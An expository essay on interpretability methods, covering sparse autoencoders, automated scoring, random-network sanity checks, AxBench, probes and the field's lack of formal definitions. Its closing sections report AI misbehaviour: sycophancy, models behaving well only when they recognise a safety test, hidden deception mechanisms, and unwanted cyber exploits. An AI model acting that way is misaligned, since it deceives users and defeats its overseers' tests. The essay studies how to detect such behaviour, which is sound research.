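Elhage and colleagues thought it was important not to settle on a definition too early. Waiting was reasonable in 2022, but it left researchers unsure which results counted as failures. For example, two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features. If a feature is just a unit of an SAE, both sets qualify, but if it is something that large networks reliably represent, many of the unshared ones are probably artefacts.

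Feature absorption raises the same difficulty. An SAE may have a feature for words that start with S, but the feature stays inactive on "short" because a more specific feature for "short" activates instead. Researchers count this as an error because they expect the general feature to respond to every word that starts with S, although the training loss doesn't require it to.

### Automated interpretability scores

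An SAE with tens of thousands of features has too many for people to label, so researchers get language models to label and score them:

1. Collect passages of text in which the feature is active, often including those where it is most active.
2. Ask a language model to describe what these passages have in common.
3. Give the description to a second model, or to the same one again, and ask it to predict where the feature is active in other passages.
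4. Score the description by how well the predictions match the feature's real activations.

In the original 2023 version, the model predicts the strength of each activation, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the real values. In a version called fuzzing, which takes less compute, the model is given passages with certain words marked and judges whether the marks are in the right places. Both scores are a kind of simulatability, with a language model as the reader and a single feature in place of the whole network.

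The score measures how well a description predicts when a feature is active, but not whether the network uses the feature. A feature that responds to the word "Tuesday" and has no effect on the output could score perfectly. The score also depends on which passages are tested. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported significantly lower scores on randomly chosen passages than on a mixture that included passages where the feature was most active, although SAE features still scored higher than the alternatives.

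Average interpretability scores can also mislead, as Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained in March 2025. In their hypothetical example, an SAE has 10,000 features, of which 9,900 each respond to one particular pair of words and score 0.9. The other 100 reproduce the activations by themselves, have no clear meaning and score 0.5. The average over all features is 0.896, which looks excellent. But if all 100 unclear features and one clear feature are active on a typical word, the average over active features is only 0.504. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting an average weighted by how often each feature is active.

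### SAEs on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested the scores much as Adebayo and colleagues had tested saliency maps. They trained SAEs on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. Some copies were entirely random, while others kept the trained model's numbers representing each word. They then calculated fuzzing scores for 100 features from each SAE.

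In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In smaller models the trained version did better, consistent with an earlier study of single-layer networks. As a further control, a trained model received random noise in place of words, and its scores were close to chance.

However, features in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider variety of words, while those in the random models still responded to only one or a few. A feature for a single word is easy to describe and predict, so it gets a high score whether or not the network has learned anything. Heap and colleagues suggest that language itself may have a sparse structure, which random networks preserve. If so, the SAEs could be describing the random networks correctly, and the mistake would be to treat a high score as evidence of learned computation.

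Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model but randomised parts of the SAE. In one version, the features' directions were random and fixed. In another, the directions could move only a limited distance from random starting points. In a third, the weights that determine when each feature is active were random. The scores were close to those of ordinary SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for changing one attribute of an entity without affecting others.

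In the second version, directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, but a direction could still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with any target. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so these SAEs could still learn a great deal.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true directions they knew. They made each activation by adding up about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Some directions appeared far more often than others, as seems to happen in real networks. Four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 features, accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, almost all common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent, and 99.9 per cent when all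 the directions were equally common.

The random networks and random SAEs are control experiments that didn't require a definition of a feature. The tests on artificial data defined a feature as one of the directions used to generate the examples, and an SAE succeeded if it recovered that direction. Of all these tests, they came closest to using a formal definition to expose a failure. That definition applies to a real network only if the network's activations are sparse sums of directions.

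### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. A scan covers so many small regions that some will seem to respond by chance, and the analysis did not correct for this.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has a similar problem. They ran 300 film reviews through a BERT language model with random weights. Several patterns in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. The network had learned nothing, but even a random network turns different words into different numbers, and a probe can use those numbers to classify reviews.

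Their simplest remedy is to apply the same method to randomised copies of the network and accept a finding only if the trained network scores unusually high compared with them. For example, if 3 of 99 randomised copies score at least as high as the trained network, the finding has a p-value of (3 + 1) ÷ (99 + 1), or 0.04. When Méloux and colleagues tried a test of this kind on probes, it removed some false discoveries and substantially reduced the apparent size of other effects.

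They call this a very low bar, because a method can beat random networks and still give one of many incompatible explanations. The deeper requirement is identifiability, which means that different explanations must predict different observations:

if θ ≠ θ′, then P(θ) ≠ P(θ′)

Here θ and θ′ are two explanations, and P(θ) is the distribution of observations that θ predicts. The two SAEs in the colour and shape example violate this condition. They reproduce the same activations, so no number of activations could show which one has found the network's own features. A formal definition can reveal this problem, which tests on random networks cannot do. A formal definition similarly allowed Sutter and colleagues to prove that unrestricted alignment maps rule out almost nothing.

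### AxBench

Other researchers avoided the question of what a feature is by giving SAEs a job to do. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested how well various methods could steer a language model, which means making it bring a chosen concept into its answers. They took 500 concepts for each of four places in two Gemma models. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was

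3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of the three gives zero. A second test measured how well each method detected the concept in a text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt (for detection, asking a model whether it is there) | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT, a form of representation finetuning | 0.741 | not tested |
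| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its automatic label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature, chosen using labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

The last two rows suggest that bad labels caused much of the SAEs' trouble with detection, as Wu and colleagues partly acknowledge. But choosing better features did not improve steering.

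Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebutted the steering result. They labelled features by matching them with users' tags on online forum posts, such as "baseball". Features chosen this way steered nearly as well as LoRA, a common finetuning method that scored 0.615 in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting a somewhat unfair comparison, because developers train these models to follow prompts. They kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, so their result shows that some SAE features steer well, not that a typical one does.

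Dropping the step that screened features for their effect on the output reduced performance only modestly. So for these features, a label based on where the feature is active also predicted what it does, as Barez and colleagues' definition requires.

### Probes and DeepMind's decision

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on a task that seemed to suit them. They trained probes on a language model's activations to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page. If SAE features correspond to concepts, a probe that uses a few of them should be less likely to learn irrelevant details, especially when data are scarce or unreliable.

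For each of 113 datasets, they imagined a practitioner who tries several kinds of probe and keeps the one that does best on validation data. They then added SAE probes to the options. With plenty of data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 datasets, and average accuracy on new examples fell slightly. Adding SAE probes did not improve average performance when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced. In direct comparisons, SAE probes also did not beat ordinary probes when some labels were wrong, and they did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts, such as when the test texts were in another language.

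Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar test on detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised with tricks absent from the probe's training data. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, scoring above 0.999 on the new tricks. A probe using one SAE feature could not fit the training examples. A probe using about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the new tricks. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

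The team then gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority. Smith and colleagues write that their result alone would not have changed their direction, but that it agreed with other negative results, including those from AxBench and from Kantamneni and colleagues. They thought that if SAEs were a big advance, it should be easier to find tasks on which they beat simpler methods. They also doubted that networks contain a single true set of concepts.

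Practical tasks caused a leading team to change its research, which definitions have seldom done. But Smith and colleagues could not tell from these tasks whether the SAE had failed to learn a feature for harmful intent or the model had no such feature. To distinguish these cases, they would have needed to know what a feature is, independently of what an SAE finds.

### SAEs as a source of hypotheses

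Unlike linear probes, SAEs don't need examples of the concept a researcher is looking for, so they can reveal things nobody thought to check. Smith and colleagues used one to find that only the harmless requests in their data contained questions, so a probe could have done well by looking for question marks. They corrected this before comparing the methods. Because the correction also helped the linear probe, their results somewhat understate the SAE's usefulness.

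But finding such problems may not require an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar ones by looking at the texts that an ordinary probe responded to most strongly. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they still thought it reasonable to work on more ambitious kinds of SAE, as long as researchers did not assume the current ones were good.

In a November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues recommend SAEs for exploration, when a researcher wants to know what features exist. For a concept chosen in advance, they recommend linear probes and distributed alignment search, which are more direct. This fits MIB's finding that SAE features located known variables no better than single neurons did. CHIVE's null result is a reason for caution about exploration too, since a list of active features did not help readers judge what had caused a model's behaviour.

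Barez and colleagues therefore suggest three checks on any candidate feature from an SAE: whether removing it removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the concept, and whether it affects anything else. A researcher can run these checks on one feature at a time, without assuming that the SAE's other features are real.

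## How often definitions are used, and why most are not

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 617 interpretability papers and found that most do not formally define what an explanation should achieve. Work on sparse autoencoders is typical in this respect. Researchers disagree about why most papers lack a definition and whether that matters.

### Counting definitions

The papers came from three large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, from 2023 to 2025. Moshkovitz and colleagues also looked at smaller samples from CVPR, a computer-vision conference, and ACL, a language-processing conference. The table gives the percentage of papers that claimed to do each thing.

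| Claim | NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR | CVPR 2025 | ACL 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes a new method as its main contribution | 77 | 77 | 66 |
| Tests faithfulness | 56 | 62 | 55 |
| Is mainly about mathematical theory | 20 | 4 | 2 |
| Proposes a new metric | 17 | 12 | 20 |
| Runs a user study | 11 | 19 | 20 |
| Gives a formal definition | 11 | 0 | 4 |

By subtraction, at least 45 per cent of the papers in the main sample claim to test faithfulness but do not formally define their objective. Even the theoretical papers usually deal with issues peripheral to explanation.

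Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, labelled each paper by answering 20 yes-or-no questions about what the paper claimed, so a paper that claimed to test faithfulness counted as doing so, however poor the test. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 22, an error rate of about 12 per cent. Errors at that rate could produce a figure of 11 per cent even if no paper contained a definition. The model could also have missed definitions that do exist. The share of papers with a definition ranged from 7 to 16 per cent at individual conferences, so it is probably low, but the exact number is unreliable.

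The wording of the question also matters, because Gemini had to decide whether a paper claimed to define mathematically what interpretability or explainability entails, and many useful definitions are narrower. For example, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies a side effect of superposition. When a network squeezes many features into a small space, a large weight can join two features that never occur together in real text. Someone reading the weights like a computer program would see a connection that does nothing useful.

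An earlier note offered two definitions of this interference. The first was the difference between a network's actual weights and the "real" ones hidden in them. The second counted an individual weight as interference if it was irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Turner and colleagues chose the second, so they had to classify weights one at a time, and they scored each weight by its effects. The definition shaped what they measured, but a survey about interpretability in general could easily miss it.

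### How people choose methods

Moshkovitz and colleagues also questioned 34 people who had used post hoc methods, 24 of them in universities. Respondents could give more than one reason for choosing their method. Eighteen (52.9 per cent) said it was easy to use or well documented, 16 said it was popular, and 10 (29.4 per cent) said rigorous research backed it. With so few people, the margin of error on each figure is around 15 to 17 percentage points. "Rigorous" is also open to interpretation, since someone who chose SHAP for its axioms could have given that answer.

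Their answers suggest they had little to guide them. The group's 24 mentions of feature attribution methods covered 16 different methods. Eight people did not know which method to choose, nine did not know how to set its parameters, and 15 did not know how to check the quality of the result. Even so, 26 of the 34 said the method had helped them significantly or moderately.

In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people who work on language applications and got a less positive answer. Eleven said current methods were not sufficient for their goals. The two results are compatible, because a method can help someone and still fall short of what they need. Both groups are small, and people who like explanations may have been more willing to take part in the first study.

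The interviewees wanted explanations that faithfully reflect what the model does, and most used SHAP, LIME or both. Dhaini and colleagues list a lack of formalism, meaning ambiguous terms and no agreed standards, as one of ten obstacles to adoption. A good definition would not fix others on the list, such as the cost of computation, unmaintained software and unclear regulations.

### Influence without definitions

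Interpretability research can influence people who never use its definitions. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this influence within natural language processing. They built a network of 185,384 papers from every paper at two leading conferences between 2018 and 2023, the papers these cited, and the papers that cited them. Their category of "interpretability and analysis" included any work that aims at a deeper understanding of how language systems behave or work internally, which is much broader than most definitions of the field.

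A random interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1 per cent chance of having more citations than a random machine translation paper from the same year, and most citations of interpretability papers came from outside the subfield. But researchers cited the most influential interpretability papers mainly as background, and less often because they were using the papers' methods.

Mosbach and colleagues then read the titles and abstracts of 456 papers from outside the subfield that drew heavily on one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers. More than a third of the 456 proposed new methods. However, 28 of the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability did not draw heavily on any interpretability paper.

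They also surveyed 138 people, of whom 61 per cent did not work on interpretability. Most thought that progress over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability research, but not impossible. Those who worked on interpretability rated its contribution lower than the others did, perhaps because they know the average paper better, while outsiders mostly see the famous ones.

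Two years later, *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cited this study as showing that the impact of interpretability is mainly conceptual, and that most citations do not credit it with changes to training, architecture or evaluation. This reading is harsher than the study's own, even though Mosbach and Mor Geva worked on both papers. The large number of background citations supports the harsher reading, but the new methods count against it.

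Neither paper separates the influence of definitions from other influences. Many of the new methods built on findings about how models learn from examples in the prompt, or on datasets for detecting stereotypes. Such work can be useful even if no one has defined exactly what an explanation is. When respondents said what the field was missing, a quarter mentioned a unified understanding or a bigger picture, and a tenth mentioned agreement on reliable methods.

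### Laborious tests and unwelcome results

Shlegeris thought causal scrubbing failed to spread partly because it was annoying to implement and made researchers' explanations look bad. If this is true of exact tests in general, researchers have a good reason to avoid them unless reviewers require them.

The argument assumes that researchers know about suitable tests and choose not to run them to avoid a bad result, but some evidently don't know of any. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, 15 people had no idea how to check an explanation.

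Researchers have also adopted some tests that can make their methods look bad. The check that scrambles a network's weights discredited Guided Backprop, but it still spread. It is easy to run, and a new method has a fair chance of passing. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency have the same advantages. The effort a test takes and the risk of an embarrassing result therefore probably affect which tests researchers run, which is worrying because they will tend to choose lenient ones. But these factors don't explain why so many papers include a test without defining what it is for, since a lenient test could have a definition too.

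### Conditions that cost too much to check

Some definitions are impractical because nobody could confirm that a real network meets them. Confirming that a set of features is sufficient in Marques-Silva and Huang's sense requires ruling out every exception. If 100 yes-or-no features are free to vary, there are 2¹⁰⁰ inputs to consider.

A clever algorithm might avoid going through them all, but there is a reason to doubt that any algorithm could do so quickly for every network. A small network can represent a logical formula such as

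(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d) and …

and output 1 when the values of a, b, c and d make the whole formula true, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the network outputs 0 for some input, and someone claims that no features need to be fixed to guarantee this. The claim is true exactly when nothing satisfies the formula. A fast way to check claims of this kind would therefore also be a fast way to find out whether any formula can be satisfied, which is the standard example of an NP-complete problem. No algorithm can solve every such problem in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

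Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that checking sufficiency is hard in this sense for neural networks with several layers, and that finding the smallest sufficient set is harder still. Both tasks are fast for linear models. Adolfi and colleagues later proved that many versions of the search for circuits are intractable even for simple networks, including versions that accept an approximate answer. Some more modest versions are manageable.

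These are results about the worst case. A network that people have trained to recognise dogs is unlikely to contain a fiendish logic puzzle, so ordinary networks may be easier. And researchers can often settle for less than certainty. If 1,000 randomly chosen inputs contain no exception to a claim, then we can be 95 per cent confident that exceptions make up less than about 0.3 per cent of inputs, because

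0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

That answer is good enough for most research, though perhaps not for a safety claim, where the rare exceptions are the ones that matter.

Even when it is hard or impossible to confirm that an explanation meets a formal condition, a counterexample may easily show that it doesn't, so the condition can still rule out bad explanations. The difficulty of checking a condition also doesn't explain why most papers never state one, since stating it takes only a paragraph.

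### One definition for many purposes

Doctors, loan applicants and engineers want different things from an explanation, so perhaps no definition could suit them all. Kevin Murphy's prediction that interpretability will never have a universal mathematical definition fits this view. The philosopher Maya Krishnan went further in 2020, arguing that "interpretability" stands in for several problems, such as justifying a decision or detecting discrimination, and that people can often tackle these problems directly.

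Barbiero and colleagues reply that a definition can be universal and still refer to the user, as three of their four conditions do. "Fits the wearer" is likewise a single standard for shoes, although no shoe fits everybody. This is a fair answer to the claim that a universal definition is impossible, but the practical difficulty remains. Someone still has to describe the user's concepts and ways of reasoning exactly, and two researchers could describe the same user differently.

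A field can also manage with many definitions, one for each purpose. Moshkovitz and colleagues ask for no more than this, and they don't insist that it be purely mathematical. Their favourite example is the counterfactual explanation, which tells someone the smallest change that would have led to a different decision:

choose x′ to minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

where x is the original input, f is the model and d measures the size of the change. Suppose a lender adds an applicant's income in thousands of pounds to five times the number of years in their current job, and approves a score of 65. Someone who earns £50,000 and has been in the job for a year scores 55. They could reach 65 by earning £10,000 more or by staying for two more years.

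Which change is smaller depends on d. The raise is smaller if d treats a year as equal to £10,000, but waiting is smaller if a year equals £1,000. So someone has to choose d, just as someone using Shapley values has to choose what the model does when a feature is missing. But d has a plain meaning here, how hard the change would be for the applicant, and people can argue about that sensibly. The definition also makes it clear what to fix when an explanation is useless. If the smallest change is to be ten years younger, we can exclude changes to age.

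Differing purposes may not be the main reason for the lack of agreement. If they were, we might expect people who apply explanations in finance, medicine and recruitment to disagree more than academics do, but Dhaini and colleagues found that practitioners used simpler and more consistent terms than researchers. This is a hint at best, since the study had only 15 interviews. It also concerns what people mean by words like "explainability", not whether they would accept the same formal condition.

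### Rewards for new methods

Conferences accept papers for novelty, and a new method is an obvious way to provide it. Orgad and colleagues complain that conferences can accept a paper for methodological novelty alone, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". Moshkovitz and colleagues want reviewers to treat the formulation of a problem as a contribution in its own right.

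The 77 per cent figure is consistent with this, but there is no comparison with the rest of machine learning, where new methods are also the usual product. Orgad and colleagues accept that these incentives also exist outside interpretability. They think the difference is that a new method elsewhere has to do better on an established benchmark, while interpretability has no equally clear signal of success.

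Incentives might even encourage definitions. Integrated gradients and SHAP both came with axioms, which helped make them attractive. A researcher who can prove that a new method is the only one to satisfy some reasonable-looking conditions has a better paper, but may choose the conditions to suit the method. Incentives may therefore explain more about which definitions appear than about why there are so few. They also help explain why a definition has so little effect when it implies that researchers should drop a method, since nobody gets a new method out of it.

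### Whether theory should come later

Researchers found deep learning's successful architectures before anyone had a theory of why they worked, and interpretability might develop the same way. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider three versions of this argument: that consensus will emerge from trial and error, that existing methods are too flawed to be worth formalising, and that new methods bring useful results now, while foundations may take years.

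Their most important reply is to the first objection. They say that deep learning could measure its progress, while interpretability can't. They reply to the second that foundations could be goals and tests for methods that don't exist yet, rather than theorems about today's methods. They accept that informal work can help in the short run, but expect it to lead to more dead ends.

The claim that interpretability has no signal of progress is less true than it was, now that AxBench, MIB and CHIVE each provide one. DeepMind's decision about SAEs showed that researchers respond to such results. But these benchmarks measure whether a tool is good for a particular job, such as steering a model, so they are a good substitute for a definition only if that job is what we wanted the explanation for.

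Potts wants the field to do deeper theoretical work and also to produce more concrete improvements to models. He compares AI researchers who reject theory to epidemiologists who think they don't need genetics. But he doesn't say which theory he means, and his argument that deep causal theories always prove useful in the end is hard to test, since we tend to remember the ones that did.

### Practical results instead of definitions

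Orgad and colleagues propose judging interpretability partly by what it enables people to do outside the field. They describe work along two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action, from a vague remark that it could help with safety to exact instructions. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action works. They would still include exploratory research, but want researchers to keep track of its uses. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 per cent of submissions had at least one reviewer who complained that the work was not actionable enough.

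Google DeepMind's team has gone further in changing its own work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues describe moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems they think matter directly for the safe development of very capable AI. They measure progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real problem and can be tested today. They also recommend trying simple methods first, such as prompting or reading a model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only if those fail.

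There are good reasons for this change. Potts points out that when an update made GPT-4o extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and developers fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, neither step required identifying a circuit. In August 2025, Potts wrote that he still could not point to a case where interpretability had made AI safer.

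Critics of the pragmatic approach worry about what it will miss. The forum post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to judging interpretability tools by a chosen downstream metric. A commenter on the DeepMind announcement argued that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and imagined Newton or Darwin trying to do so before they had their theories. David Bau has defended curiosity-driven research on similar grounds. These arguments support research without an immediate use, but they don't show whether that research needs exact definitions, and Darwin managed without an exact definition of a species.

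Others think researchers are giving up on full understanding too soon. Cammarata's working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, and that most neurons can now be understood even in models with trillions of weights. He and others found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of an early image network. He reports that with ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are easily interpretable. How much this matters depends heavily on what counts as "easily interpretable". For example, the "bullring" neuron looked easy to interpret, but Mu and Andreas found that it also responded to tennis courts.

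### Whether "actionable" is a definition

Orgad and colleagues define interpretability work as actionable if it produces insights about a model that inform or guide actions towards some goal outside interpretability. They count something as an action only if people would not have done it otherwise.

This description is clear, but it is not a formal definition, because people who agree on the facts could still disagree about whether it applies. Suppose a heatmap shows an engineer that a model for reading X-rays relies on a hospital's watermark, and she retrains the model. She might have retrained it anyway when it did badly at another hospital. Whether the heatmap was actionable depends on what she would have done without it, which nobody can observe.

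An experiment could make the idea exact. We could give the explanation to half of a group of engineering teams, chosen at random, and compare what they do:

effect = share of teams that retrain with the explanation − share that retrain without it

This is much like the gain in simulatability, but for actions instead of predictions. It would also depend on the people and the task.

One of the criteria Orgad and colleagues suggest is mechanistic faithfulness. An explanation meets this criterion if intervening on the parts it identifies has the predicted effect and leaves unrelated behaviour alone. For example, if we think we have found the part of a language model that compares two items when it sorts a list, we should be able to swap those items by intervening on that part. This test is very close to an interchange intervention. The proposal was supposed to make definitions less important,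 but applying the criterion still depends on them, because a researcher has to decide which interventions to test, what to count as unrelated, and how flexible the map between the model and the explanation can be. Sutter and colleagues proved how much the last choice matters.

Orgad and colleagues' list of successes includes representation finetuning, which they cite as a precise method with demonstrated value, inspired by interpretability findings. The method also owes something to the definition of causal abstraction, since its formula is nearly the same as that of distributed alignment search, which came from that definition.

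### What practical tests miss

A false explanation can lead to a good decision. Suppose a researcher thinks that a direction in a model's activations represents deception, and removes it. The model's rate of false statements falls from 20 per cent to 5 per cent, and its scores on other benchmarks don't change. Removing the direction is a concrete action supported by good evidence. But the direction may actually represent confidence, so that the model now says "I don't know" instead of guessing. It would then lie as often as before when it knew the truth and had a reason to hide it. Testing the model in new situations might reveal the mistake, but only if someone thought to include that situation, and a researcher who believes the explanation has no reason to.

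Incomplete explanations can be useful too. Orgad and colleagues credit the discovery of induction heads with influencing the design of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, and Potts credits it with improving other models of the same kind. The standard account of these heads recovered only 35 per cent of their contribution when tested with causal scrubbing. But designers of a new architecture needed only a rough idea of what the heads did, and they could test whether their design worked. Ruling out hidden behaviour in the heads would require explaining the other 65 per cent.

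A test of usefulness also depends on the alternatives. If a new way of prompting a model makes an interpretability method unnecessary, the method's explanations become less useful, though they are still as true as before. Explanations can also become more useful later. Geva and colleagues suggested in 2021 that some layers of a transformer work like a memory that looks up stored facts. Orgad and colleagues place this work low on both concreteness and validation because it recommended no specific action, but other researchers later used the idea to edit facts in models.

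The most serious gap is in showing that a model lacks something. A regulator might want to know, for example, that a model has no hidden mechanism for deceiving its users. If the model behaves well, there may be nothing to fix and no change in behaviour to measure, so success on a practical task can't show that the mechanism is absent. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that verifying such claims is largely unsolved, even for models whose weights are public. Any method for doing so would need an exact account of what counts as such a mechanism.

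Practical work runs into smaller versions of this problem. Nanda began *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the DeepMind announcement, with Anthropic's research on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model may behave well in a safety test only because it recognises the test. Researchers can try to suppress that recognition inside the model and run the test again. If the model then behaves worse, this suggests that it had behaved well because it recognised the test, but only if the researchers suppressed that recognition and not something else, such as its general caution. Interpreting the experiment therefore still depends on whether a description of some activations is faithful.

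Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey says it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise. One reason is that models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss more. Another is that AI systems, including Claude, have done things their developers did not want, such as cyber exploits against real people and systems, and the team increasingly has to find out why.

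That is a practical question, but answering it means identifying a cause, and researchers have to decide what counts as one. CHIVE counted an edit to a prompt as mattering only if it changed how often a behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points. That threshold would be far too high for a rare and dangerous action. An edit that cut the rate from 2 per cent to zero would have eliminated the behaviour but would not have met CHIVE's threshold.
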